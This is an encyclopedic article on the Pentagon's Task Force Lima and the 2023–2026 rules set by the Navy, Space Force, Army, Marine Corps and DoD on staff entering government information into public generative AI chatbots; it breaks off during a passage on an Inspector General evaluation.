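# Task Force Lima and the Pentagon's rules on staff use of generative AI

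## The task force and the problem of public chatbots, August 2023

Task Force Lima was a temporary group in the United States Department of Defense that studied generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a typed request. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set it up in August 2023, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central office for data and AI, ran it until December 2024. During that period, the department's military services, combatant commands, defense agencies and other major components wrote their first rules on whether staff could use public chatbots such as ChatGPT at work. Since September 2025, official texts have also called the department the Department of War.

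A public chatbot is a commercial service on the open internet, outside the department's control. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone with a browser could use it. Federal agencies soon began to worry about what their employees were typing into such tools. In June 2023, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, told employees and contractors to limit their use of the tools on its network and equipment, citing the risk of leaks to unauthorized platforms (Cooper, 2023). By late September, the Department of Defense had also urged its components not to enter government information into publicly accessible models, according to DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision* (2023).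 It cited operational security, the practice of denying adversaries information that could reveal what the military is doing.

### What happens to a prompt

Suppose a staff officer pastes part of a draft into a public chatbot and asks for a shorter version. The pasted text and the request, which together make up the prompt, leave the department's network for servers that the vendor owns or rents, because the model runs there and not on the officer's machine. The vendor's system has to read the text to answer the request. The department then depends on the vendor's security and terms of service, and it cannot retrieve the text.

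In *Large Language Models*, Lieutenant Colonel Jeremy DeLaCerda, a legal adviser at Air Force Global Strike Command writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two dangers of using public chatbots. The first, which many other online services share, is that the vendor may store what users enter. The risk then depends on how well the vendor protects the stored copy, which employees, business partners or governments can access it, and whether later changes to the terms will give others access. DeLaCerda's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that reached American users in January 2025. It kept its data on servers in China, and shortly after the launch researchers found a security gap that exposed more than a million records, including user inputs.

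The second danger is specific to AI. A vendor may use people's prompts to train later versions of its model, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, so one person's prompt could in theory appear in an answer to someone else. DeLaCerda considers this less likely than the first danger, since vendors do much of the training in a controlled stage before anyone uses the model. When DeLaCerda checked vendors' terms in March 2025, OpenAI let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and Anthropic used prompts only if users opted in. Such terms change, and opting out does not remove the first danger, because the vendor may still keep the prompt in its records.

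Officials did not always distinguish between the two routes. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran experiments for the CDAO, warned in March 2024 that careless use "could be repopulating data back out into kind of the internet". He was speaking on a panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, which published the transcript as *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Storage is the more certain route because it doesn't require a model to be retrained on the data and then include it in an answer to a stranger.

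The department uses the word "spill" for the entry of protected information into a system not authorized to hold it. A later case at a civilian agency suggests how ordinary such an act can be. In a letter to Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Grassley (2026) cited a Politico report that Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, none of the files was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off security alerts and a departmental review. The agency replied that Gottumukkala had used the tool under an authorized temporary exception, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. Permission to use a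 chatbot does not settle which documents may be entered into it, so rules for staff have to cover both.

Prompts that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, one clerk might ask a chatbot to tidy up a request for cold-weather clothing, another might want help with a bus schedule to an airfield, and a third might need a polite note postponing a unit's family day. None of these prompts contains a secret, but a person who has all of them, with their times and account names, can guess that a unit is about to leave, roughly when, and for what climate. The formal version of this problem is "classification by aggregation", in which items that are unclassified individually become classified in combination. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), the public summary of the task force's final report, lists it among the security concerns specific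 to the department that still needed research. An opinion article in Defense Daily compares a single prompt to one football play-call and the accumulated prompts to the whole playbook. The vendor is well placed to combine the prompts, as is anyone who breaks into its records. Each employee sees only one prompt and cannot judge what it would reveal alongside the others.

DeLaCerda doubts that stripping sensitive details from prompts solves the problem. The line between protected and unprotected information is often unclear, and removing facts from a prompt makes the answer vaguer, so users will always be tempted to put some back.

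### Which information may go where

Rules on chatbots therefore depend on the kind of information in a prompt. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the department's security requirements for cloud services, sorts information into numbered Impact Levels by its sensitivity and the harm its loss would cause. The table uses the levels in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

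| Kind of information | What it covers | Lowest level of cloud service that may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Information that officials protect because its release would harm national security | Impact Level 6, for information up to Secret |
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard, such as health, personnel or law enforcement records | Impact Level 4 |
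| Other non-public | Internal unclassified material without the CUI designation | Impact Level 2 if of low sensitivity; Impact Level 4 if it is military mission data |
| Approved for release | Anything cleared for the public | Impact Level 2 |

Impact Level 5 (IL5) also covers CUI, along with unclassified national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or the command of forces. DISA requires a high standard of confidentiality and integrity at IL5, compared with a moderate one at Levels 2 and 4. Staff can therefore give a chatbot authorized at IL5 much of the material that they must never enter into a public chatbot.

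The basic rule for CUI predates ChatGPT. A March 2020 department instruction, which DeLaCerda cites, restricts official business involving CUI to the department's own systems or approved contractor systems. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification and CUI across the government, applied the same principle explicitly to AI. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or into any environment that does not meet the standards for such information. The prohibition applies even if the vendor promises not to train on prompts.

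In August 2023, there was little to decide about classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI). It was unclear whether staff could use public chatbots for other everyday work, such as unmarked internal emails, unfinished briefings or questions about published regulations. The department's advice to keep "government information" out of public models could mean nearly all of this material or only the sensitive part.

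The rules also refer repeatedly to NIPRNet (the Non-Secure Internet Protocol Router Network), the department's network for unclassified work, and SIPRNet, a separate network that carries information classified up to Secret. A website is not permitted for official use just because a NIPRNet computer can load it, as Gregory Allen of CSIS and the head of the task force agreed at the March 2024 panel.

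An authority to operate (ATO) is the formal security approval that a system needs before it may run on a department network. For a commercial cloud service, DISA describes two steps. DISA first assesses the service and, if satisfied, gives it a provisional authorization. Then an authorizing official for the part of the department that wants the service weighs the risk that the intended use poses to that part's information, and accepts the risk by issuing an ATO. An employee who opens a public chatbot in a browser skips both steps, so no authorizing official has accepted the risk.

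### The memorandum of August 10, 2023

Hicks created the task force in a two-page memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of defense agencies, which the department has released under the title Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Hicks wrote that generative AI opened new opportunities and posed "significant new risks", and gave the task force five objectives:

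- to speed up promising generative AI projects and joint solutions;
- to bring scattered development and research efforts into one community of practice;
- to evaluate solutions against the department's usual checklist for a new capability, which runs from doctrine, organization and training to facilities and policy;
- to drive education and build a culture of responsible implementation and use;
- to coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

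The objectives mostly concern projects. Only the fourth might cover an employee using a chatbot in a browser on their own. Hicks did not mention ChatGPT or public chatbots, and she set no rule for staff.

The CDAO was to chair the task force through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, working with the offices responsible for policy, research, acquisition, intelligence and information technology. The task force would share its lessons with the Responsible AI Working Council, where components could use them in their own initiatives and policies. The council would also coordinate generative AI activities across the department. Matters that needed higher attention would go through the CDAO Council to the Deputy's Management Action Group, the deputy secretary's senior management forum.

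Under Hicks's wording, the task force would "provide guidance and make recommendations for the relevant policy-making bodies to address", which left policy to the bodies that already made it. The word "guidance" leaves some doubt, since a Pentagon document with that name can bind people in practice. But the task force had no authority to publish official guidance on generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, a November 2023 article based on an interview with the task force's head. It could draft guidance for the CDAO's leadership to approve, as it did with the department's interim guidance that autumn. Its later products were to go to the CDAO Council for a decision on policy. In July 2024 Radha Plumb, by then head of the CDAO, said the task force was "providing its recommendations up to me", according to Defense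 One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force is trying to answer a lot*.

Hicks's Department of Defense memo refers readers to an attached charter and a governance plan for the specific roles and responsibilities, but neither is public. The memo is marked "Unclassified When Separated from Attachments", so the attachments presumably contain protected material. The memo and officials' later accounts agree, but the charter could contain details missing from both.

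### Eighteen months and a demand for chatbots

The task force's commander was Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, a supply officer trained in mechanical engineering and operations research. His previous assignment had been to modernize the Navy's logistics software. CDAO (2023) announced his appointment on the day of the memo and invited staff across the department to submit use cases, meaning descriptions of work they wanted generative AI for. By November Lugo had a core team of about 15 people and, DefenseScoop reported, close to 500 contacts elsewhere who handled the subject as a side duty. The name "Lima" came from the "L" in "large language model". The planners kept it when they widened the subject to generative AI, before Hicks signed the charter.

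Lugo had 18 months, a limit that does not appear in the memo. In the CSIS transcript, Lugo attributed it to Hicks, who by Lugo's account wanted answers before the group could disappear into "rabbit holes" and study the problem forever. The limit would have run to February 2025, but the office closed the task force in December 2024, according to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*.

The use cases came in quickly. Hicks spoke of more than 180 in November 2023, and Lugo of nearly 230 the following March, from junior enlisted personnel as well as from Strategic Command. Some were specialized, such as the analysis of battle damage, but most were not. At a CDAO symposium in February 2024, Lugo estimated that staff were asking only for a chatbot in roughly 60% of the cases, according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'*. Lugo's estimate is good evidence of what the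 task force received, but it doesn't measure what share of the whole workforce wanted a chatbot, because it covers only people interested enough to submit a use case.

Staff use became a central question for the task force, although its founding memo had not raised it, because employees could already open a public chatbot in a browser. A tool for assessing battle damage reaches its users only after someone has paid for it, built it and obtained an authorization to operate (ATO), and officials can refuse at each stage. The largest part of the demand was for chatbots, and in practice individual employees would decide whether to use them, many times a day and mostly unobserved.

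The public tools were also better. Lugo called the open internet "the wild", the department "the zoo", and isolated enclaves within the department "the cages". The task force preferred models that it could run in those enclaves, but Lugo conceded to CSIS that the latest models, which users wanted, were on the open internet. Hicks had told reporters in November 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI, but that many of the proposed uses could be valuable with oversight, DefenseScoop reported.

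Lugo did not think every use of public chatbots was dangerous. One favorite example was a chaplain who wants help with a sermon and can use an openly available tool with "no issue". The hard cases were riskier than a sermon but less sensitive than a personnel file, and the CDAO's leadership and the components themselves had the authority to decide them.

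## The first rules, September to November 2023

Jane Rathbun, acting chief information officer of the Department of the Navy, issued guidance on large language models on September 6, 2023, less than four weeks after Hicks created the task force. On September 29, the Space Force told its staff to temporarily stop using web-based generative AI. The CDAO issued interim guidance for the whole Defense Department later that autumn.

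At least one component had acted even earlier. The Department of the Air Force's *Use of Large Language Models*, a short entry in its procurement rules, refers contracting staff to a memo. The memo's file name gives a signing date of June 22, 2023, and includes the words "Informational Memo", which suggest advice rather than an order. The Space Force is part of the Department of the Air Force, but the memo is on an internal site, so outsiders cannot tell how far the later rules departed from it.

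### The Navy Department's memo

Rathbun's first concern, according to Federal News Network's report on the memo, was that language models save every prompt, which makes them an operational security risk. This was a prudent assumption about public chatbots, but it is too broad for all language models, since any prompts stored by a model on the Navy's own computers would stay with the Navy.

Rathbun applied existing policies to sensitive information rather than making a new rule, because staff who entered it into an unregulated model might release it by accident. Those policies included the ones on content the department labels "distribution A", which means it is approved for public release. DeLaCerda cites the memo as confirming that the 2020 instruction on controlled unclassified information (CUI) covers language models.

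The advice on operational use was new. Rathbun wrote that commercial models such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA were "not recommended for operational use cases" until the necessary security controls had been approved for use in controlled environments. DeLaCerda points out that this applied even to prompts that contained no CUI.

"Not recommended" is weaker than "prohibited", but readers did not always distinguish the two. DeLaCerda first calls the passage a recommendation and then, in the next sentence, a "no operational use" rule that could prohibit a tool. Neither DeLaCerda nor Federal News Network reports a definition of "operational". A patrol plan is clearly operational and a retirement speech is not, but it is unclear whether a maintenance summary for a ship about to sail counts.

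Much of the memo covered how users should handle the tools' output. Rathbun told them to review it critically for hallucinations (false statements that look correct) and to fact-check both their inputs and the outputs. They also had to check the credibility of sources and deal with possible intellectual property problems. Programmers had to review and test AI-generated code in a controlled environment, separate from any live system, before using it. These instructions suggest that Rathbun expected staff to keep using the tools. In practice, the memo left room for non-operational use of public chatbots with non-sensitive material, provided that a person checked the result.

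Rathbun made each organization's leaders accountable for vulnerabilities, violations and unintended consequences that their users created. This gave commanders a reason to forbid what the memo only discouraged. The Navy also planned to set rules for language models and provide access to them through Jupiter, its data and analytics platform.

### The Space Force pause

Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, addressed the memo of September 29 to all Guardians, as the service calls its workforce. Journalists who saw or obtained the memo reported its contents. According to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes, Costa paused the use of any government data in web-based generative AI tools and wrote that the tools "are not authorized" on government systems without specific approval. That approval had to come from Costa's office, according to *US Space Force pauses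 use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

The pause went much further than Rathbun's advice. Federal News Network reported that it applied even when the input was publicly accessible or unclassified with low confidentiality. For example, a Guardian without an exemption could not ask ChatGPT to shorten a speech already on the Space Force's website.

Costa attributed the pause to "data aggregation risks" and also mentioned cybersecurity, data handling and procurement requirements. Bloomberg found no further explanation in the memo. "Data aggregation" most likely refers to the risk that prompts that are harmless individually could be revealing in combination. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction for press officers, lists "information that would be classified by compilation" alongside classified information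 and CUI.

If Costa had this in mind, it helps explain why the pause was so broad. A rule that sorts texts one at a time will approve a whole series of individually harmless texts, which a general pause would stop. A pause may even make sense for published material, since a vendor could learn something from which press releases officers were studying and what they asked about them. But "data aggregation" could also just mean that vendors were collecting a large store of government data, which an intruder might steal.

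Costa wrote that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce". The memo also highlighted her office's participation in Task Force Lima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. Her office was therefore working with the task force when it imposed the strictest known rule of that autumn. No press account suggests that the task force asked for the pause or objected to it.

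The usual estimate that the pause affected at least 500 people comes from Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, a company that sold access to several language models. He counted Guardians who had used Ask Sage, so the figure leaves out those who used ChatGPT or another public chatbot directly. A Pentagon spokesperson could not verify the company's user numbers.

Costa planned to release new guidance within 30 days, or by October 29. Major Tanya Downsworth, a spokesperson, said only that it would "possibly" come within that time. There is no public record of the Space Force issuing the guidance on schedule, or of when the pause ended.

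In February 2025 Seth Whitworth, a senior Space Force official for cyber and data, spoke of the service's 2023 pause as a past event. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*, he said the service had worked with the Department of the Air Force and the Department of Defense to "re-establish some of those guidelines", but he gave no dates for this work. An undated report, Potomac Officers Club's *US Air Force Sets Up Environment for Generative AI Experimentation*, describes an Air Force Department policy for safe testing of generative AI within its Office 365 software, with training for Guardians as well as airmen. This policy could be part of the same work, but the report does not connect it with the pause.

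By June 2024 Guardians could experiment with NIPRGPT, a chatbot from the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Shaw's *NIPRGPT*. The Space Force also ran a contest for uses of generative AI, and Space Systems Command described three of the proposals, which ranged from fitness plans to data management and translation. The service was clearly encouraging some use by then. But Costa had always allowed tools with specific approval, so access to NIPRGPT does not prove that the Space Force had lifted its restrictions on ChatGPT.

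### The interim guidance

The department has not published the interim guidance. What outsiders know of it comes mainly from a CDAO spokesperson, who summarized it by email for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*, an article of November 9, 2023. The guidance was the task force's first output on policy, and Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, directed it. The spokesperson stressed that it did not override existing legal, cybersecurity or operational policies, and highlighted four points:

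- Components should set up governance processes instead of banning the tools outright. They should document the risks of each use, decide which risks are acceptable and why, and plan how to reduce the rest.
- Staff must not enter classified information or CUI, such as personal or health data, into publicly available tools. Any data, code, text or media that they do enter must first have approval for public release.
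- Staff are accountable for outcomes and decisions that they reach with the help of generative AI, and should verify everything the tools produce.
- Staff should preferably label documents that they create with the help of these tools.

In the spokesperson's wording, only the restrictions on input are plainly mandatory. The department "urges" components to adopt governance processes, advises users to check outputs and encourages labeling.

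Those restrictions settled much of what had been unclear in August. The ban on CUI already existed, but the requirement for release approval also covered nearly all everyday office material that was neither CUI nor published. An unmarked internal email or an unfinished briefing may contain no CUI, but normally nobody has approved it for public release, so staff could not paste it into a public chatbot.

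Read literally, the rule would also require every question to be approved for release before anyone could ask it, because a typed question is text. That would make a public chatbot almost useless, and the spokesperson's summary does not address the problem. The 2025 instruction for press officers is more practical. It bars putting non-public information into commercial AI outside the department's control, whether in a query or a pasted document, so a press officer can ask a question without clearance if it reveals no non-public information.

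The date of the interim guidance is uncertain. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) dates it October 15, 2023, as does an earlier U.S. Marine Corps message to communication staff. The 2026 message may repeat the earlier entry, so the two don't count as independent confirmation. Both also wrongly code the guidance as "MCO", the abbreviation for a Marine Corps order, and October 15 was a Sunday. In the messages' favor, both date the Navy memo September 6, which matches DeLaCerda's citation and the reference list in the U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

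DefenseScoop's article is consistent with the October date, since it described the guidance as recently issued and gave no signing date. Martell's office probably completed the document in mid-October, and the press learned of it about three weeks later.

### A ban alongside advice against bans

Costa signed the memo pausing the Space Force's use of the tools about two weeks before the likely date of the interim guidance, so the pause did not defy the department. The CDAO had urged components not to impose outright bans but had not forbidden them, and DefenseScoop reported that the military services were encouraged to publish more restrictive guidance of their own. The Space Force could therefore keep its pause in place.

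The two approaches still differed. The CDAO wanted components to examine the risks of each use, while the pause applied regardless of risk. Costa's memo allowed for approvals, however, and Downsworth said the service would study how to manage risk and encourage pilot programs. If Costa's office had approved many uses case by case, the practical difference would have been small, but there is no public count of such approvals.

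Chaillan told Bloomberg that the pause was "a very short-sighted decision". He had been the first chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force before resigning in 2021, so he knew the services well, but he also had a commercial interest in Ask Sage, which charged $30 a month. Some users in the department paid for it themselves. Chaillan also objected that the department might build its own tools, which would have competed with Ask Sage, at great cost to taxpayers.

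Chaillan's most persuasive argument, which does not depend on his product, was that staff who cannot use a chatbot on government equipment will turn to personal devices and accounts. He said this creates more "shadow IT", meaning technology people use at work without their organization's approval. The department would then be less likely to notice a mistake. The Gottumukkala case gives this some support, because uploads from a personal phone might not have set off security alerts. Chaillan gave no figures on how many Guardians had moved to their own devices.

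Chaillan's claim that the pause would put the United States "years behind China" was weaker, because Costa had planned to replace the pause with new guidance after a month. Chaillan also argued in a September email to Costa and other senior officials that the Air Force had already approved Ask Sage. This argument had some basis, since a Pentagon spokesperson had said in July that services and agencies could temporarily authorize the platform for unclassified information releasable to the public. But Ask Sage was still seeking authorization for controlled information, so its existing approval covered only the least sensitive material.

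The Space Force defended the pause as a way to protect its own and its members' data while it worked out how to use the technology. Whitworth later recalled "a whole lot of unknowns" and a fear that data would leak. A Pentagon spokesperson was sympathetic, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department had to safeguard sensitive data and mentioning "valid concerns" about whether users could trace and trust the models' answers.

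Lugo, the head of the task force, argued for keeping access in the interview that DefenseScoop quoted in November. Lugo said public models were useful for first drafts and other work not specific to operations. People in the department were also running experiments to learn more about the models, which required access. Lugo therefore preferred to remind staff of the existing law and policy on operational security and CUI.

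Lugo said the world was still learning how much of a model's training data or other users' prompts someone could extract by questioning it. His approach relied on staff to keep sensitive material out, which they can do when a document is marked but not reliably when the danger comes from the combination of many people's prompts. The spokesperson's four points did not mention that problem.

A short pause is a reasonable response to that uncertainty because it does little harm and gives officials time to find out what staff are doing and write rules for it. Chaillan's point about personal devices becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts, and the Space Force never publicly said how long this one lasted.

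### An illustration with three texts

In this invented example, an officer without special approval to use ChatGPT wants it to summarize a published press release, a unit roster with home addresses and medical details, and a classified report. The officer is using a government computer. The table shows how each of the three policy documents would apply, based on the press accounts and, for the interim guidance, the CDAO spokesperson's summary.

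| Text | Navy Department memo | Space Force memo | Interim guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published press release | Acceptable for non-operational work if the officer checks the summary; not recommended for operational work | Forbidden during the pause | Acceptable; the officer must answer for the result, should check it and may label it |
| Roster with personal data | Forbidden under the existing CUI rules | Forbidden during the pause | Forbidden as CUI |
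| Classified report | Forbidden under the existing classification rules | Forbidden during the pause, as well as under the existing classification rules | Forbidden as classified information |

The results differ only for the press release. All three documents barred staff from putting the roster or the classified report into ChatGPT, as the older rules on protected information already did. So once the interim guidance was in force, the disagreement over the pause was about material already approved for public release and what staff might reveal through their questions about it.

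A naval officer had to follow both the Navy memo and the interim guidance. For an operational task, such as preparing a commander for a port visit, the Navy's advice would discourage using ChatGPT even for the press release. A Guardian could ask Costa's office for approval to use Ask Sage, but approval would not have allowed its use for the roster because the platform's authorization was limited at the time.

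If the officer deleted the names, addresses and medical details from the roster, the remaining list, perhaps of ranks and specialties, might no longer count as CUI. Under the interim guidance the officer still couldn't enter it, because nobody had approved the edited list for public release. The Navy memo is less clear on this point. The press account mentions existing policy on sensitive information and on distribution A content, but no general requirement that every input have release approval. In September, a naval officer with an unmarked list and a routine administrative task could reasonably have thought that ChatGPT was allowed, but by November the department did not allow this use.

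## From interim guidance to detailed rules, 2024 to 2026

When the CDAO issued its interim guidance in autumn 2023, a spokesperson confirmed that more detailed guidance would come from Task Force Lima, DefenseScoop reported. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, signed a memo first, on June 27, 2024, and the CDAO followed on July 12 with the Guidelines and Guardrails memo for the whole department. The Army's memo is public, but the CDAO releases its own only to authorized staff.

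### The Army memo

The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Garciga, 2024) set separate duties for people who build or own a tool, people who use it, and the commands they work for.

Garciga advised developers and owners to make clear which systems rely on generative AI and to let users reject the output. They should record where the training data came from and test each tool in a controlled environment, since the same prompt can produce different answers. They should also use existing models where practical.

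Users have "sole responsibility" for what they enter and for accepting the output, and they should expect no privacy. Garciga distinguished a tool's output from the work a user makes with it. A soldier is not to blame if a chatbot invents a regulation, but is responsible for any briefing he or she copies it into. Users should therefore "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and label any document they create wholly or partly with these tools.

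Garciga discouraged commands from banning generative AI and asked them to weigh its benefits against its risks, much as the CDAO had in the interim guidance. This similarity is not evidence that the task force contributed to the Army memo, whose 15 references include neither the interim guidance nor any task force document.

Garciga held users of public chatbots to the existing rules on security and classification and did not repeat the CDAO's requirement that every input be approved for public release. But the memo also makes data stewards, the officials who set policy on access to data, responsible for approving any release of data before its use outside the department's network. Public chatbots are outside that network, so a soldier who wanted to paste in an unmarked internal email would apparently need a steward's approval, though the steward might not have to clear the email for public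 release.

The most detailed procedure covers the use of government data to build or retrain a model. Suppose a command wants to train a commercial model further on its maintenance records. If the tool runs on the department's network, an authorizing official must approve it first. If it runs on a commercial network, the command should ask Garciga's office for approval and submit:

- a description of the tool, its developer and its users;
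- a plan, approved by the command, for which data it will use and how it will protect them;
- an explanation of how the tool will connect to existing systems;
- a list of outside contractors, software and services involved;
- a description of security measures, such as encryption, access controls and audit trails.

This procedure suits a planned project but fits poorly when a vendor reuses ordinary prompts for training. Government data may then help retrain a model even though no command planned it and nobody filled in the forms. The memo leaves that risk to the individual user.

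### The Guidelines and Guardrails memo

Outsiders know the CDAO's memo of July 12, 2024 only through documents that cite or apply it. The U.S. Marine Corps' December 2024 guidance cites it for the types of model that carry risk, which include image generators as well as language models. The 2025 Department of Defense instruction for press officers requires staff to follow the memo when they check whether official information is fit for release, and a footnote gives an address where authorized personnel can request a copy. None of these references shows whether the memo kept, relaxed or tightened the interim guidance's restrictions on what staff may enter into public chatbots.

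The GenAI Toolkit, a set of questions and tools for people who run generative AI projects, gives the fullest public account of how the memo works in practice. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced the toolkit on December 11, 2024. The office adapted it from its November 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit, which the office describes as a voluntary process.

A project leader who wants a chatbot to answer staff questions about travel rules, for example, starts with a prescreening guide, which helps determine whether generative AI is the right technology. A searchable copy of the rules might be enough, and it would not make up rules. If generative AI is suitable, the leader works through the stages of the product's life in order, from design to use. Each stage has questions to answer and tools for addressing the risks they reveal. The CDAO added 33 tools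 for risks specific to generative AI.

Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, described this as translating "our rules into a tool kit". However, the toolkit helps only people who have a project. An officer who opens a public chatbot to shorten an email doesn't go through a design stage or prescreening.

### Marines and press officers

The Marine Corps guidance of December 4, 2024 covers individual use more directly, and much of it repeats the Army memo word for word. It keeps some of the Army's reference letters, which don't match the Marine list. For example, it cites the department's cybersecurity instruction as "reference h", which is correct in the Army memo, but item h on the Marine list is a civilian profile of generative AI risks.

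Like Garciga, the U.S. Marine Corps discourages commands from banning generative AI. It holds users responsible for what they enter, for the output they accept, and for the products and decisions they make with the help of AI. The headline of Breaking Defense's *‘Distrust and verify’* (2025) comes from an instruction to users that first appeared in the Army memo.

Some of the changes made the rules firmer. Army users "should" label their documents, while Marines are "responsible for labeling" them. The Marine Corps also requires units to register every pilot project with its Service Data Office and tells commands to set up groups of specialists to assess the available tools.

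Garciga had required approval for tools on commercial networks when government data would be used to build or retrain a model. The Marine version goes further, making commands ensure that anyone using generative AI on a commercial network obtains an authority to operate (ATO). Read literally, this would stop a Marine from using almost any public chatbot, even for a published press release. Yet the same guidance makes Marines responsible for what they enter into "publicly accessible" systems, which implies that they may use them. The ATO rule was probably meant for projects, but a cautious commander could read it as a ban on public chatbots.

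Two months later, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced the guidance to the whole force and urged commanders to advocate for suitable uses.

DoD Instruction 5400.19, effective July 28, 2025, has stricter wording but applies only to public affairs work. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's head of public affairs, approved it. It bars all non-public information from commercial AI tools outside the department's control. For other tools, a component's chief information officer helps decide what kinds of information each one may hold. Components' contracts must also state how vendors may use and keep the department's data, which covers prompts.

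A checklist attached to the instruction complicates the rule on public chatbots. It prohibits any use unless staff will enter "only information approved for public release". This is the same test as in the interim guidance, and read literally it would prohibit even a harmless typed question. The checklist refers back to the main text, so the main text's looser rule, which bans entering non-public information, is probably the one intended.

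The Department of Defense also began requiring some labels, which the interim guidance had only encouraged. Press officers must disclose the use of generative AI when it created content central to a published product. If it only improved the wording, a notice is usually recommended rather than required. Components can adopt stricter rules but not looser ones.

### The task force's final report and closure

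Plumb closed the task force on December 11, 2024, the day the toolkit came out. The task force had submitted a detailed final report, but the office released only the executive summary, Plumb told reporters in remarks quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

In that summary, the CDAO reported widespread opportunities for generative AI that only experiments could reveal. It also listed the obstacles: false answers, security weaknesses, limited testing methods, and shortages of skilled people and computing power. The department's rules for buying technology and authorizing it on networks were another obstacle, because they had not kept pace with changes in generative AI and its security risks.

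The main recommendation was to keep running pilot projects and remove obstacles to expanding the best of them. The office wanted ATOs that the whole department would accept, so that a tool approved in one component would not have to restart the process in another. It also wanted to maintain a dashboard of approved language models. For users, it recommended education and "plain-language guidance" on what the systems can and cannot do.

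Only one of the next steps listed in the summary concerned public chatbots. To avoid accidental spills through "employee queries to commercial and unsecured GenAI services", the CDAO advised the department to expand secured experimental platforms such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two chatbots that staff could use inside the department. The 2023 rules had instead told staff what to keep out of public tools.

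The advice accepts that people who want a chatbot will find one, which was part of the argument that Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, had made against the Space Force's pause. The reasoning is sound, but the summary contains no count of spills, so outsiders cannot tell how often staff had put protected information into public services.

The summary also recommended closing the task force as an independent unit and divided its work among permanent offices. The CDAO kept the lead on guidelines and guardrails, with support from the department's policy office.

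The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell succeeded the task force. The CDAO runs it with the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's link to Silicon Valley companies. According to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, Plumb said the task force had made enough progress to justify a cell "for actual execution". Jon Elliott, the cell's deputy director, called it the "natural evolution" of the task force in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*.

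The new cell had little to do with rules for staff. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reported a budget of $100 million: $35 million for four pilots, about $40 million for small-business contracts, $20 million for computing and test environments, and about $5 million for experiments with users. The task force had sorted its use cases into 15 areas for the cell to work on, from command and control to health records. None of them was a general office chatbot, although Lugo estimated that most submissions had asked for one.

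### The classification guide

By Lugo's own standard, the task force may not have finished its work. In February 2024, Lugo told DefenseScoop that the task force was writing a classification guide for language models, and said, "I have to have that done in order to claim 'mission complete'" (*CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*).

A classification guide tells staff which information is classified and at what level. This one was to cover classification by aggregation. Besides clues to a unit's movements, Lugo mentioned maintenance manuals that reveal more as a set than separately. People could already assemble such material by hand, but a language model can do it faster and from far more sources. Lugo also said that a model may produce something that looks classified but is false, and that the reader may not be able to tell. Task force officials were also helping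 an interagency team write similar guidelines for the rest of the government.

There is no public record that the CDAO issued the guide. The executive summary does not list it among the task force's achievements, and recommends more research on the problem the guide was meant to address. The task force may have completed a restricted guide, as the CDAO did with the Guidelines and Guardrails memo, or put one in the unpublished report. But the call for more research suggests that any such guide left the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

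The 2025 instruction forbids press officers to enter such combinations into a system not authorized for them, but it does not explain how to recognize these combinations.

### The Inspector General's finding

A month before the task force closed, the department's Inspector General found wider gaps in the CDAO's policy work. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), dated November 14, concerned AI policy in general rather than chatbots. As of June 2024, three basic documents were still drafts:

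- a plan to carry out the department's AI strategy of November 2023;
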